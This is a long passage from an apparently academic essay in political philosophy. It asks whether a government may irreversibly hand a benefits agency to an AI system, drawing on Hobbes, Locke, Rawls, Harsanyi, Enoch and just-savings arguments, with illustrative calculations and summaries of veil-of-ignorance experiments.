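Thomas Hobbes thought total submission was possible and even wise. In *Leviathan* (1651), people escape a war of all against all by agreeing with one another to authorise everything a sovereign does. The sovereign isn't a party to the agreement, so he can't break it, and subjects can't release themselves by claiming that he has. If they kept a right to judge him, they would disagree about when he had gone too far, and with nobody to settle the dispute they would be back at war.

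A modern Hobbesian could make a similar case against an off switch. Whoever controls the switch has power over everyone who depends on the system. A new government might threaten to stop payments to a region that voted against it, or rival parties might fight over the controls in a crisis. Nobody can use a system as a weapon in this way if nobody can stop it. That is a real advantage, and a reason someone who cares about the claimant might prefer the irreversible version.

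Locke objected that this kind of reasoning supposes people are careful to protect themselves from polecats and foxes but "think it Safety, to be devoured by Lions". The threat to cut off payments is a good reason to share control of the switch between parliament, courts and regional governments, or to require a long delay before anyone uses it, but not a good reason to have no switch.

Even Hobbes holds that subjects must obey only as long as the sovereign can protect them, and that nobody can give up the right to defend his own life. A subject may disobey an order to go without food, medicine or anything else he can't live without. Someone who would go hungry because the system wrongly refused her claim could therefore ignore its ruling without breaking the agreement Hobbes describes. Hobbes would be less sympathetic if she merely thought the rules were unfair.

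Robert Nozick takes the most permissive view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He believes a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. On his theory, people own themselves and may give away what they own. If he is right, Locke and Mill are wrong about what an individual can agree to, and a person who knowingly and permanently placed her whole life under an AI system would be bound by that choice.

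It doesn't follow that a government may do this for her. Nozick adds that "some things individuals may choose for themselves, no one may choose for another". On his view, a million people could each choose to sign themselves over to the agency's system, but 999,999 of them could not sign for the last one.

Real populations won't be unanimous. If each person independently has a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that everyone agrees is about 37% in a town of 1,000 and less than one in 20,000 in a town of 10,000. People influence one another, so the chance would be higher in a close-knit community, but at the same rate of agreement a country of forty million would still have about 40,000 people who said no. Nozick's example of the willing slave therefore does little to justify a government ceding control on everyone's behalf.

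### Slave, beneficiary or citizen?

Suppose the agency's system works as its designers hoped. It acts in claimants' interests, makes fewer mistakes than any human official and explains its decisions clearly, but nobody can remove it. Comparing this with slavery may seem absurd, since the system doesn't own the claimant or profit from her work, and she can leave the country if another will admit her.

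The comparison holds in one respect. A slave who eats well because his master is kind has no remedy if the master changes. Locke thought that early peoples had made the mistake of trusting some excellent man to rule them with no safeguard except his goodness, and later found that he had "Successors of another Stamp". They didn't feel secure until they had placed lawmaking in an assembly. An AI system can also have successors, for instance when its supplier retrains it or it updates itself. So a claimant who has good reason to trust today's version still has little reason to give up all control over the next one.

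Mill worried about despotism even when the despot ruled well. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagines a despot of "superhuman mental activity" who manages everything for a passive people, and he asks what sort of human beings they would become. They would have no reason to think about public affairs, since their thinking would make no difference. This is a strong argument against wanting such a ruler, but people who understood it could still vote for one because they preferred comfort.

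Trusteeship is a better analogy for the revocable agency than slavery. When parents leave money to a young child, a trustee may invest it without asking the child, but she must follow the terms of the trust and act for the child's benefit, and a court can remove her if she doesn't. Locke describes the legislature's power as a trust. A system that applies parliament's purposes, publishes its results and can be removed is a plausible trustee, perhaps a better one than some governments. If no one could remove it, the claimant would have to rely on it to act well, and trust law is meant to avoid that kind of reliance. Unlike the child, the claimant is also an adult, and courts don't usually put competent adults under guardianship just because someone else would make better decisions.

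A stronger defense of the permanent handover would compare it to a constitution. Constitutions bind people who never voted for them, and many are deliberately hard to change. Two thirds of both houses of Congress, or a convention that the states request, must propose an amendment to the US Constitution, and three quarters of the states must then ratify it. Germany's Basic Law bars amendments that would affect a few principles, including human dignity and democracy. If earlier voters may protect those principles from a later majority, perhaps they may protect benefits in the same way.

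But a constitution mostly limits what later governments may do and leaves other decisions to them. People can also read it before they ratify it. The agency's system makes new choices every week about who gets paid, how much and on what conditions, so voting to make it permanent means accepting a long series of decisions that nobody has made yet. Judges do make new and sometimes surprising decisions under old constitutions, but they retire, and elected politicians usually help choose their replacements. Germany's unamendable principles also have a different purpose, which is to remove a few options so that citizens can keep choosing among the others.

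A constitution could treat the system like an independent central bank, which sets interest rates without asking ministers but works under a mandate that the legislature can rewrite. This would still be a trusteeship, and it would give a defender much of what they want by keeping politicians away from individual claims. The irreversible agency is most like an absolute monarchy over one area of life. That is far short of slavery, but it gets closer as the agency takes control of more areas.

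### Deciding for other people

One reason consent on someone else's behalf is harder to defend than consent for oneself is that the claimant knows things about her own life that the government doesn't, and she will be harmed by a mistake. The government therefore has reason to be careful, but a very well-informed government could partly address this concern.

A deeper reason is that respect for a person's choices can justify only what she does to herself. If the claimant gives away her savings, we may think her unwise but still accept that the choice was hers. If her member of parliament votes to give away her right to challenge the system, the choice is the member's, so a defence of the vote has to rest on something else, such as the claimant's interests or the need for common rules.

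Parents and guardians show how demanding that defence usually is. A mother can consent to an operation that her son can't undo, provided it is good for him, but she can't sell him into service for life, even to an employer who would treat him well. Rousseau made the same point about whole peoples, saying that even if a man could give himself away, he couldn't give away his children, because their liberty belongs to them.

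Parliament has wide power to decide what happens to people, but it would take a separate argument to show that it may also decide that nobody they elect will ever again have a say in the matter. Governments do make irreversible decisions for other people, and some, such as declaring wars in which conscripts die, are far more serious than the design of a benefits system. It may therefore seem odd that representatives may not automate an office. But a government that sends a conscript to war doesn't gain a right to govern his family for ever, and voters can remove it for sending him. Permanently giving up control would be hard to justify even by a good argument from the claimant's interests, because those interests include being able to correct the system when it is wrong about her.

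### "Always retain control"

Some politicians now say that people should never give up control of AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, went much further and called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. One is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use.

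The word "always" makes this sound like an inalienability principle, with no exception for a country that votes to give control away. But Burnham's reasons are mostly about danger. He warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling. A government that accepted only this reason could change its mind once engineers had built a system it trusted. Locke and Mill would still object, because they are concerned with what people have the power to give away, however safe the recipient.

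The slogan also doesn't specify which humans. A system firmly controlled by its supplier's engineers would satisfy it, as would one controlled by a dictator. Burnham also said that elected governments serving the public should shape AI's future, which is closer to what the argument from limited grant requires. It matters a great deal to the claimant whether she can help remove the people who can step in.

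A permanent ban on giving up control also binds later voters, who may want to give it up, but it binds them far less tightly than a handover would. They can repeal the ban and hand over control then, but they may have no way to reverse a handover they think was a mistake.

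## Hypothetical consent and handovers that cannot be undone

A government that can't show that people agreed to a handover may say that they would have agreed if asked under fair conditions. This is an appeal to hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give under specified conditions. We rely on it in ordinary life, as when a doctor gives an unconscious stranger a blood transfusion partly because the stranger would presumably agree if awake. The minister in charge of the benefits agency might say that the claimant, too, would accept the AI system if she put aside her dislike of change and looked at the error rates.

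Nobody can check the minister's claim as it stands. It becomes a serious argument only when someone spells out the conditions of the imagined choice and works out what people would choose. The American philosopher John Rawls (1999) did both in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971.

### Behind the veil

In Rawls's imagined situation, which he calls the original position, people choose principles of justice for their society. Each wants to do as well as she can by her own standards, without envying the others or taking an interest in how they do. They choose behind what Rawls calls a veil of ignorance, so they don't know their class, talents, religion or aims in life, or even whether they like taking risks. They also don't know how rich or advanced their society is, or which generation they belong to. They know the general facts of economics, politics and psychology. They also assume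 that they want more rather than less of the things that help with almost any plan of life, such as liberty, opportunity and income.

Nobody behind the veil has a basis for bargaining. A rich man, for example, can't hold out for low taxes if he doesn't know that he is rich. Rawls says that because the same arguments will convince everyone, we can treat the agreement as the choice of one person picked at random. No actual meeting is needed, since anyone can enter the original position at any time by reasoning without the information that the veil hides.

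Rawls argues that these people would choose two principles. The first gives everyone equal basic liberties, including political ones such as the right to vote. The second allows economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the worst-off as much as possible. He calls this last requirement the difference principle.

They choose principles first and institutions later. Among other things, the principles settle what *A Theory of Justice* calls "the forms of government that can be established". People then write a constitution, pass laws and apply them to cases, learning more about their society at each stage. Gabriel (2022) points out in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that the level of technology is among the things they don't know when they choose principles.

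The parties in the original position can't approve the agency's system, because they don't know whether their society has computers. They could adopt a principle about how far anyone may hand over power, and the government would then have to show that its system respects that principle. The minister has skipped these steps.

### Choosing by the worst outcome

Rawls compares the case for his two principles to a rule called maximin. It says to rank the options by their worst possible outcomes and take the one whose worst outcome is best. He thinks this is a poor rule for most decisions, and suitable only when three things are true to a high degree:

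1. The person choosing has no reliable idea how likely the various outcomes are.
2. She cares little about gaining more than the minimum that the rule guarantees her.
3. The other options could turn out in ways she could hardly accept.

Suppose we measure the benefits reaching the worst-off group in points. If human caseworkers keep deciding claims, the group gets 40. A revocable AI system gives the group 60 if it works and 35 if it fails, because the agency can bring the caseworkers back after some disruption. An irreversible system gives the group 80 if it works and 0 if it fails. The 80 is higher than the 60 because the state saves the cost of keeping human staff in reserve. Let *q* be the chance of failure, which we assume is the same for both systems.

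| Option | If it works | If it fails | Expected benefit, *q* = 10% | *q* = 50% | *q* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Revocable delegation | 60 | 35 | 57.5 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Irreversible delegation | 80 | 0 | 72 | 40 | 8 |

The worst outcomes are 40, 35 and 0, so someone using maximin would choose no delegation whatever *q* is. Someone who goes by expected benefit would compare 60 − 25*q* for the revocable system with 80 − 80*q* for the irreversible one. The irreversible system has the higher expected benefit only if *q* is below 20/55, or about 36%. Between 36% and 80% she would choose the revocable system, and above 80% she would keep the caseworkers.

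Maximin looks much too cautious here. It requires giving up a likely gain of 20 points to avoid a possible loss of 5, even if the chance of failure is one in a million. Rawls discusses a more extreme version of this problem, in which one option gives 0 or *n* and the other gives 1/*n* or 1. As *n* grows, the second option's guaranteed advantage shrinks to almost nothing and the first option's possible gain becomes enormous, yet maximin always favors the second. Rawls replies that his principles are not meant for such abstract possibilities, which real societies don't offer. That may be so, but a choice between a safe 40 and a risky 60 isn't unusual.

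Rawls's three conditions give a better answer. If the claimant can live on 30 points, she could accept a fall to 35. The third condition then fails, and Rawls gives no reason to use maximin to choose between the caseworkers and the revocable system. The condition does hold for the irreversible system, which could leave her with nothing permanently. His reasoning therefore excludes the irreversible system and leaves the other two open. If she needed 38 points to live on, it would exclude the revocable system as well.

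The first condition also fits the irreversible system better. An agency that supervises its software can estimate the failure rate from years of appeals. But those records cover a system whose mistakes officials were catching, so they are much weaker evidence of how it will perform when nobody can. An irreversible system also has longer to go wrong. If it has a 2% chance each year of failing permanently, the chance that it has failed passes 36% in the twenty-third year.

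### Harsanyi's case for playing the odds

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar veil differently in 1953. He thought someone who doesn't know who she will be should assume she has an equal chance of being anyone. In a society of *n* people with well-being levels *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, her expected well-being is the average, (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*. A rational person behind the veil would therefore choose the society with the highest average, so Harsanyi's argument leads to utilitarianism.

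In a 1975 critique of Rawls, John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York with a tedious job who gets a much better offer in Chicago. To take it she has to fly, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, she should stay in New York, however small the risk.

Rawls can fairly reply that the traveller knows crashes are very rare, so Rawls's first condition isn't met. He and Harsanyi disagree about what to do when nobody knows the odds. Harsanyi would treat each position in society as equally likely. Rawls says that people behind the veil have no basis for any such calculation, and that they must also be able to justify their choice to descendants who will live with it. Neither argument is obviously decisive. If you know only that an urn contains red and black balls, it seems reasonable to bet as if half are red, but it doesn't seem reasonable to stake your children's freedom on that guess.

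Harsanyi's view also allows for more caution than the example suggests, because he averages well-being rather than points. An extra ten points matter more to someone who has none than to someone who has seventy. For example, if well-being rises with the square root of the benefit, the irreversible system is better for the worst-off group only when *q* is below about 17%. But Harsanyi also counts everyone else's well-being, so if the system saved millions of taxpayers a little money, their gains could outweigh a disaster for a small group of claimants. Rawls's parties would want to rule that out.

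A supporter of the handover could try to use Rawls's own theory. The difference principle requires lawmakers to maximise the prospects of the worst-off, and "prospects" could mean expected benefits. By the time parliament considers the agency's system, the veil has mostly lifted and members may have an estimate of *q*. If *q* is 10%, a member can say that the irreversible system offers claimants 72 points against 57.5. Maximin doesn't clearly exclude that argument, because Rawls uses it to choose principles, not laws. The better Rawlsian reply comes from his first principle.

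### When liberty is not for sale

Rawls ranks the equal basic liberties above economic gains, so a society that can effectively establish them may not give up any part of them for more income. Suppose the irreversible system takes away a basic political liberty, because citizens can no longer change how the state treats people in need. Parliament must then choose between the caseworkers and the revocable system, even if *q* is 0 and claimants would certainly get 80 points under the irreversible one.

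The handover may not take away a basic liberty, since claimants can still vote, speak and stand for office, and parliament still controls schools and taxes. But Rawls ranks liberty first because, he says, people behind the veil think of themselves as able to revise their aims and have a "highest-order interest" in how institutions shape all their other interests. This suggests that they would have little reason to accept an institution that nobody can ever revise. One irreversible agency would damage that interest somewhat, and, as with Mill's argument about slavery, the objection gets stronger as governments hand over more.

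Gabriel adds that Rawls's list of basic liberties can grow. Some liberties, such as freedom of conscience, belong on it at any time, while others are added because people need them in a particular kind of society. Gabriel suggests that AI may have given people good reason to add a right to privacy. By the same reasoning, a society that delegates a great deal to AI could add a right to revoke that delegation.

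Rawls lets societies limit liberties when conditions don't yet allow them in full, but only as far as necessary to prepare for a time when the limits are no longer justified. A country with hardly any trained officials might use this exception to defend a temporary AI system while it trains some. The exception can't justify a permanent handover, because the limits would stay in place even after conditions improved.

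A claimant who can barely pay the rent may find this ranking high-handed. She might gladly give up her tiny share of control over one agency for twice the money. If the loss of liberty is small and the gain is large, it is hard to see why the exchange should always be forbidden. Rawls's ranking is most convincing when the loss is large or permanent, and the loss from an irreversible handover is permanent even if it is small.

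Rawls has another argument that doesn't depend on the ranking. People behind the veil won't make an agreement that they know they couldn't keep, or could keep only with great difficulty. He calls these difficulties the strains of commitment. They matter a great deal because the agreement is unanimous and permanent, so nobody can plan to drop out if she does badly.

Each person must therefore ask whether she could honestly accept the irreversible system, knowing she might be the claimant it leaves with nothing. She would have to keep supporting it, and telling her children that it was fair, with no prospect of changing it. Most people would probably resist or despair, so they could not make the promise in good faith. If a revocable system failed, she could accept a bad year and campaign to bring the caseworkers back.

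For Rawls, an irreversible system still needs her support, even though it will keep running whether or not she accepts it. He wants principles that people come to support out of their own sense of justice, and someone who simply can't resist an arrangement isn't thereby keeping an agreement.

### Asking people to choose behind a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi reasoned about what ideal choosers would do. Researchers have also put ordinary people behind something like a veil. At DeepMind, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) did this with principles for an AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, which reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game in a group of four, with fields that ranged from sparse to dense, and earned a bonus for every tree. Participants chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when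 it helped with the harvest. It could either help the players who were worst off or collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping the players with the best fields. In half the conditions, participants made this choice before learning which field they had, and in the other half they learned it first.

In four of the five studies, participants behind the veil were more likely to choose help for the worst-off. In the first study, their odds of doing so were 9.3 times those of the informed group, but the analysis included only 209 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6. The odds ratios in the two largest studies were 2.6 and 2.2. If half of an informed group chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% did so behind the veil. The effect disappeared in the fifth study, where the researchers showed bar charts of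 the outcomes and labelled the principles only "A" and "B".

Afterwards the researchers gave everyone a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, among participants who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to lose by it, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among those who had chosen the largest total harvest and now stood to lose by it, people who had first chosen behind the veil were no more likely to keep their choice (29% compared with 33%).

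Weidinger and colleagues think that the veil works mainly by making people consider fairness. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in their choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice made on other grounds. In the fourth study, participants knew that the other players were bots, so there was nobody to be fair to, yet the veil still made them more likely to help the worst-off.

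The results count a little against Harsanyi's view as a prediction about behaviour. The game placed players in the four fields at random, so they could work out their odds, and most of those behind the veil still chose to favour the worst-off rather than maximise the total. But they had only two principles to choose from. In an older experiment, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked 34 groups of five students to agree unanimously on one of four principles for distributing income. Twenty-three groups chose the highest average income with a guaranteed floor. Only one chose to make the lowest income as high as possible, and seven couldn't agree. In the agency example, a floor of 30 points would exclude the irreversible system and favour the revocable one as long as *q* was below 80%.

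In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) reran that experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The agents chose the floor in 29 of 33 groups and failed to agree in only three. The results depended heavily on the model and the language. With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to maximise the lowest income, compared with 4 of 33 with American models. When the agents' personas were in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups reached no agreement, compared with 4 of 34 in English. A government that let AI agents deliberate on claimants' behalf could therefore change what claimants supposedly would agree to by switching supplier or language.

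None of these experiments measured consent to being governed by an AI. In the DeepMind studies, one person chose a principle for an assistant in a short game. The other three players were bots, although in most of the studies the researchers told participants that these players were human. Participants couldn't choose to have no assistant, and nobody proposed one they could never switch off. Their choices are evidence about which principle people judge to be fair when they can't favour themselves. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students made a real agreement, but it covered only their own payments for an afternoon.

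The DeepMind team also had to get the participants' actual consent before starting, and could not have enrolled people on the ground that they would have agreed behind a veil. According to PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers said the question of how to decide on values for AI fairly and inclusively was "still left open".

### A contract that nobody made

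Suppose the theory and the experiments all showed that everyone behind the veil would accept the agency's system. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would say that this doesn't bind the claimant, because a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. He imagined owning a painting whose value he didn't know. He would have sold it for $100 on Monday if someone had offered, but on Tuesday he learned it was valuable. A court could hardly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday.

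The example also shows that a person's ignorance can be a reason not to hold her to a choice. Behind the veil, the claimant doesn't know that she is ill, poor and dependent on the agency. Even if she would have accepted a risky system without knowing this, she can still ask why that should count against her now.

Rawls's defenders reply that he never meant the agreement to work like a contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the agreement as a way of working out what our convictions about justice commit us to, and says that it doesn't bind anyone to duties they don't already have. This is a good defence of Rawls, but it gives the minister very little support. Any duty the claimant has to comply must come from somewhere else, perhaps a general duty to support just institutions, and the imagined agreement at most helps to show what that duty requires.

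A second objection concedes that the claimant would agree and asks what her agreement adds. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets it out in steps, which for the agency would run like this:

1. The system is entitled to decide claims because the claimant would agree to it under fair conditions.
2. She would agree because it pays people faster and makes fewer mistakes.
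3. If one thing is true because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first is true because of the third.
4. So the system is entitled to decide claims because it pays people faster and makes fewer mistakes.
5. So her hypothetical agreement does no work.

If this is right, the minister is again relying on the claim that anyone who decides well is entitled to decide, but being better with money doesn't entitle anyone to run a friend's finances.

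Enoch accepts the first four steps but thinks the last doesn't always follow. Several different physical structures can make a substance dissolve in water, and a biologist may need to know only that it dissolves. Likewise, an unconscious patient might want a transfusion because she fears death, loves her family or has a paper to finish. The doctor needs to know only that she would say yes, so her hypothetical consent matters in its own right.

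This reply is weaker when the condition is that the person would agree if she were rational, because then we are already asking whether there are good reasons to agree. It also seems to do little for the original position, because Rawls removes everything that makes one person's reasons different from another's, so everyone would agree for the same reasons.

### The blood transfusion and the salt

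Enoch still finds a limited role for hypothetical consent. He compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids it, and the other has a fear of needles that he would love to be rid of. Giving the transfusion seems permissible for the patient who fears needles, but it is at least more troubling for the Christian Scientist, because it overrides a commitment central to who she is.

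Enoch concludes that actual consent protects two things. One is a person's ability to live by her own deep commitments, which hypothetical consent can sometimes protect too. The other is her right to have the final say over certain matters, which he calls sovereignty. If his daughter won't pass him the salt because she worries about his health, she doesn't threaten any deep commitment of his, since he has none about salt. But he has the right to decide what he eats for dinner, and the fact that he would have decided differently under better conditions doesn't justify her refusal.

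The benefits agency could apply the first idea. Suppose accidents leave two claimants unable to communicate. One has a lifelong religious belief that only humans may judge other humans, while the other just found computers irritating. The agency has a good reason to give the first claimant a human caseworker even though she can't ask for one, provided it still employs caseworkers.

In politics, Enoch thinks we care about both but especially about sovereignty. A dictatorship that governed in line with everyone's deepest commitments would have that in its favour but would still be a dictatorship. He calls accounts that base political authority on hypothetical consent "hopeless". He may be too quick to dismiss theories that use hypothetical agreement only to test whether laws are just. But his verdict seems right for the minister's argument, because the minister wants hypothetical consent to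 settle who may decide.

### People who say no

Now suppose the claimant is conscious and writes to the agency refusing to let software decide her claim. The minister replies that the claimant would accept the use of software if she understood it better.

She may well be misinformed. Perhaps she thinks the system reads her private messages. Enoch gives the example of a man about to walk onto an unsafe bridge when nobody can warn him in a language he speaks. It may be permissible to hold him back, since he would presumably want that if he knew. But once an interpreter arrives, we should tell him about the bridge and let him decide for himself. The agency and the claimant already share a language, so the agency can explain the system and ask her again. If she still refuses, what she would have said under other conditions can't override her refusal.

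Her refusal isn't a veto on public policy. Parliament taxes people who object to paying, and it may likewise be entitled to run a revocable system over her objection, either because citizens had an equal say in the decision or because the system is just. The government should then give that reason and stop claiming that she has in some sense agreed. It should also expect her to keep objecting. If the handover is irreversible, the government can offer her a weaker justification, because her objection can no longer change anything even if she persuades everyone else.

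Reasoning behind the veil of ignorance is more useful to the claimant than to the minister. If people who didn't know their place in society would reject an arrangement, she can cite that as evidence that it is unfair to someone. If they would accept it, its terms may be fair, but that doesn't show who is entitled to impose them.

### What public reason leaves open

In his later work Rawls used a different kind of hypothetical acceptance. Citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion and morality, so he held that power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Anyone defending that constitution must give public reasons, which draw on widely shared beliefs, common sense and uncontroversial science rather than one group's religion or philosophy. The computer scientist Reuben Binns proposed in 2018 that public reason could also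 constrain algorithmic decisions.

Stone and Mittelstadt think this asks too much of it. Rawls wanted public reasons to be complete, meaning that they should be enough on their own to settle nearly all the questions people use them to answer. He thought this was possible for constitutional essentials such as free speech and equal political rights, but said most political questions aren't of that kind. Someone designing an automated system has to decide what counts as a fair spread of outcomes, how much risk is acceptable and how often to check the results. Reasonable people will disagree about these questions too, and no shared premise settles whether the agency should refuse 1% or 3% of eligible claimants to catch more fraud.

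Stone and Mittelstadt, drawing on Gabriel, accept that public reason may be complete enough for AI systems that belong to what Rawls called the basic structure of society, the main institutions that assign rights and shape people's chances in life. Gabriel argues that AI has entered this structure through bail decisions, welfare and credit, because it profoundly affects people's lives and helps determine whether inequalities grow over time. Stone and Mittelstadt make a further exception for groups whose members already share many beliefs, as in some professions.

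The agency's system surely belongs to the basic structure, but the company's may not. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* reports that Rawls's readers disagree about what the basic structure covers. Some include only institutions that can legally coerce people, which leaves out private companies. On that view, the packer can't demand that the board justify its system to her in public terms. But a board that controls her pay and dismissal has a profound effect on her life, especially if every other warehouse in the region runs the same way.

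Even for the agency, Gabriel's argument supports demands that are too general to settle the choice between refusing 1% and refusing 3%. Gabriel says that institutions using AI in this way must give a public rationale, so a purely private goal such as profit isn't enough. He also says that developers must test their systems and explain in non-technical terms how well the systems perform. Claimants can reasonably insist on both requirements whatever their religion or politics.

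Whether parliament may permanently give up control of the system is also a general question, and much closer to a constitutional essential than a fraud threshold is. Public reason may therefore be more useful for judging the irreversible handover than for judging the design of the software. The government can offer public reasons for the handover, such as lower costs and faster payments. But the claimant has a public reason against it that doesn't depend on distrusting machines. If the system treats her unjustly, she and her fellow citizens will be unable to correct it. It would be hard to call her unreasonable for rejecting the handover on that ground.

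## Hypothetical consent of future generations

The claimant can at least write to the agency and refuse, but her great-granddaughter can't because she hasn't been born. An irreversible handover also settles the matter for the great-granddaughter and everyone born after her. The minister can't ask them, so the minister can only say that they would have agreed.

One argument for this is that if the AI system makes the country richer, later people will inherit more, and few people turn down a larger inheritance. In Rawls's theory of what one generation should leave to the next, however, the size of the inheritance matters less than the minister supposes.

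### How much to leave behind

Rawls calls his answer the just savings principle. Each generation must maintain the just institutions it inherited and put aside some capital for its successors. Capital includes machines and factories, and the knowledge, culture and skills needed to run just institutions. He gives no exact savings rate, and says only that a poor society should save less than a rich one.

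For Rawls, the purpose of saving is to establish just institutions and keep them going. Once they are secure, justice only requires a society to maintain its capital, though it may save more. Rawls didn't think a just society had to be rich, and he warned that beyond some point more wealth could be "a meaningless distraction at best".

This end point avoids a problem for utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being across all generations. An investment made today may benefit a vast number of later people, so utilitarianism can require huge sacrifices from people much poorer than their successors. In *The good news about just saving*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen cites a model by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which the best policy is to save at least two thirds of economic output.

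Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, explains that Rawls ranks saving above the difference principle, so a generation may not run down just institutions to give its own poorest members more. But saving ranks below the basic liberties, so a generation may not give up those liberties to leave a larger inheritance.

### Which rule would you want your ancestors to have followed?

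Justice often involves giving something back, but Brandstedt (2016) notes in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position* that this idea seems not to apply between generations that never overlap. Rawls therefore had trouble explaining why anyone in the original position would agree to save. The people there know that they all belong to the same generation, but not which one. Earlier generations have either saved for them or not, and no agreement they make can change that. If they care only about themselves, they will save nothing. In 1971 Rawls avoided this problem by assuming that they represent family lines and care about their descendants, as fathers care about their sons.

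In *Justice between generations* (1977), the American philosopher Jane English rejected Rawls's solution because not everyone has children and Rawls doesn't say how much the fathers care about theirs. *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations* quotes her asking whether they would starve to send their children to college or only drive a Datsun instead of a Buick. She also complained that Rawls had assumed the wish to save, which his theory ought to have justified.

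English suggested that the parties should expect other generations to follow just principles too, and Rawls later took up this idea. In the revised version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* quotes, the parties no longer need to care about their descendants. They choose the savings principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed, "no matter how far back (or forward) in time".

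Picchio illustrates the choice with simple numbers. If nobody saves, every generation has 2. If everyone follows Rawls's principle, the first generation has 1, the second has 3 and all later ones have 5. Someone who doesn't know her generation might be in the first, so under maximin she should refuse to save. Picchio thinks she should save anyway, because having 1 instead of 2 is bearable and she could gain a lot.

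The revised test makes it hard for a generation to justify making its institutions permanent. In 1834 Parliament reformed poor relief in England and Wales so that many people could get help only by entering a workhouse. Hardly anyone alive today would want Parliament to have put those workhouses under an AI system that nobody could ever amend.

The rule "make your institutions permanent" also faces a logical difficulty, because today's government can follow it only if its predecessors didn't. If the Parliament of 1834 had made its system of poor relief permanent, today's government would have no benefits system to hand over. According to Mogensen, Rawls excludes any principle that is reasonable to follow only when other people follow a different one.

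A defender could propose a narrower rule, that a generation may make its institutions permanent once they are good enough. This rule isn't self-defeating, and people might be glad to inherit the result. But the reformers of 1834 also thought their system was good, and someone who doesn't know when she lives can't tell whether those reformers or much wiser people will apply the rule to her.

### An inheritance of 150 or 120

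Suppose the government can leave one of two inheritances. Each includes data centres, models and the AI systems that run benefits, tax and hospitals. One is worth 150, but nobody can change the institutions the AI runs. The other is worth 120, because the state pays for officials who understand the rules and can change them. Suppose also that a country needs at least 100 to support just institutions.

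The just savings principle doesn't favour the inheritance of 150 over the one of 120. Both are above 100, so later people have no claim of justice to the extra 30. They do have a claim to just institutions and the basic liberties. Rawls ranks these liberties above income, and they plausibly include some control over benefits, tax and hospitals.

Keeping a reserve of officials may also cost less than it seems. English pointed out that passing on knowledge and machines costs far less than producing them again, and mentioned "oiling the machines and recording the knowledge". Keeping a few hundred trained caseworkers and a readable manual is the same sort of maintenance. A country that gave up both would have to rebuild the profession with nobody left to teach it.

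Someone who doesn't accept Rawls's ranking of liberty can still ask which inheritance is worth more in the long run. Suppose that each generation has a 10% chance of its institutions no longer suiting the people under them, because circumstances or moral views have changed. If people can amend the institutions, they lose 10 units of value in putting things right. If they can't, the inheritance is worth only 60 units from then on.

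| Generation | Chance that the unamendable institutions still suit people | Expected worth, unamendable | Expected worth, amendable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 141 | 119 |
| 2 | 81% | 133 | 119 |
| 3 | 73% | 126 | 119 |
| 4 | 66% | 119 | 119 |
| 5 | 59% | 113 | 119 |
| 10 | 35% | 91 | 119 |

The unamendable inheritance is better for the first three generations and worse from the fifth onwards. Over eight generations it is worth less in total. A government that counted each generation half as much as the one before would still choose it, but Rawls rejects that kind of discounting because, he says, it lets the living "take advantage of their position in time to favor their own interests". The figures are invented. With a 1% chance of change, the unamendable inheritance would stay ahead for about forty generations.

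Just savings would favour the 150 only if three conditions held. First, the 120 would have to be too little, perhaps because an ageing population had raised the cost of just institutions to 130. Second, there would have to be no amendable way of reaching 130, such as higher taxes or a handover that expires after twenty years. Third, the unamendable part would have to leave people's basic liberties alone. A system that only operated flood barriers might meet the third condition, but one that decided who gets benefits, and on what terms, probably wouldn't.

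The AI would also have to stay as its designers left it, even after helping to build its successors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could guarantee how its AI systems will behave. One possibility is a system that helps to develop a successor only if the successor carries the same guarantee. According to the paper, this would probably be even harder than steering a single system, and the same technique could lock in "poorly chosen or malicious principles". If the guarantee failed, later people would live under institutions that kept changing without anyone having voted for the changes.

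The minister could instead appeal to Picchio, who argues that people in the original position would reject Rawls's end point and choose a principle requiring continual growth. That would count in favour of the 150. But in his argument they aim for the best possible outcome, which he thinks is reasonable only if none of the possible outcomes is one they could hardly accept. Living permanently under a benefits system that has stopped working for you could easily be such an outcome.

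### People who owe their existence to the system

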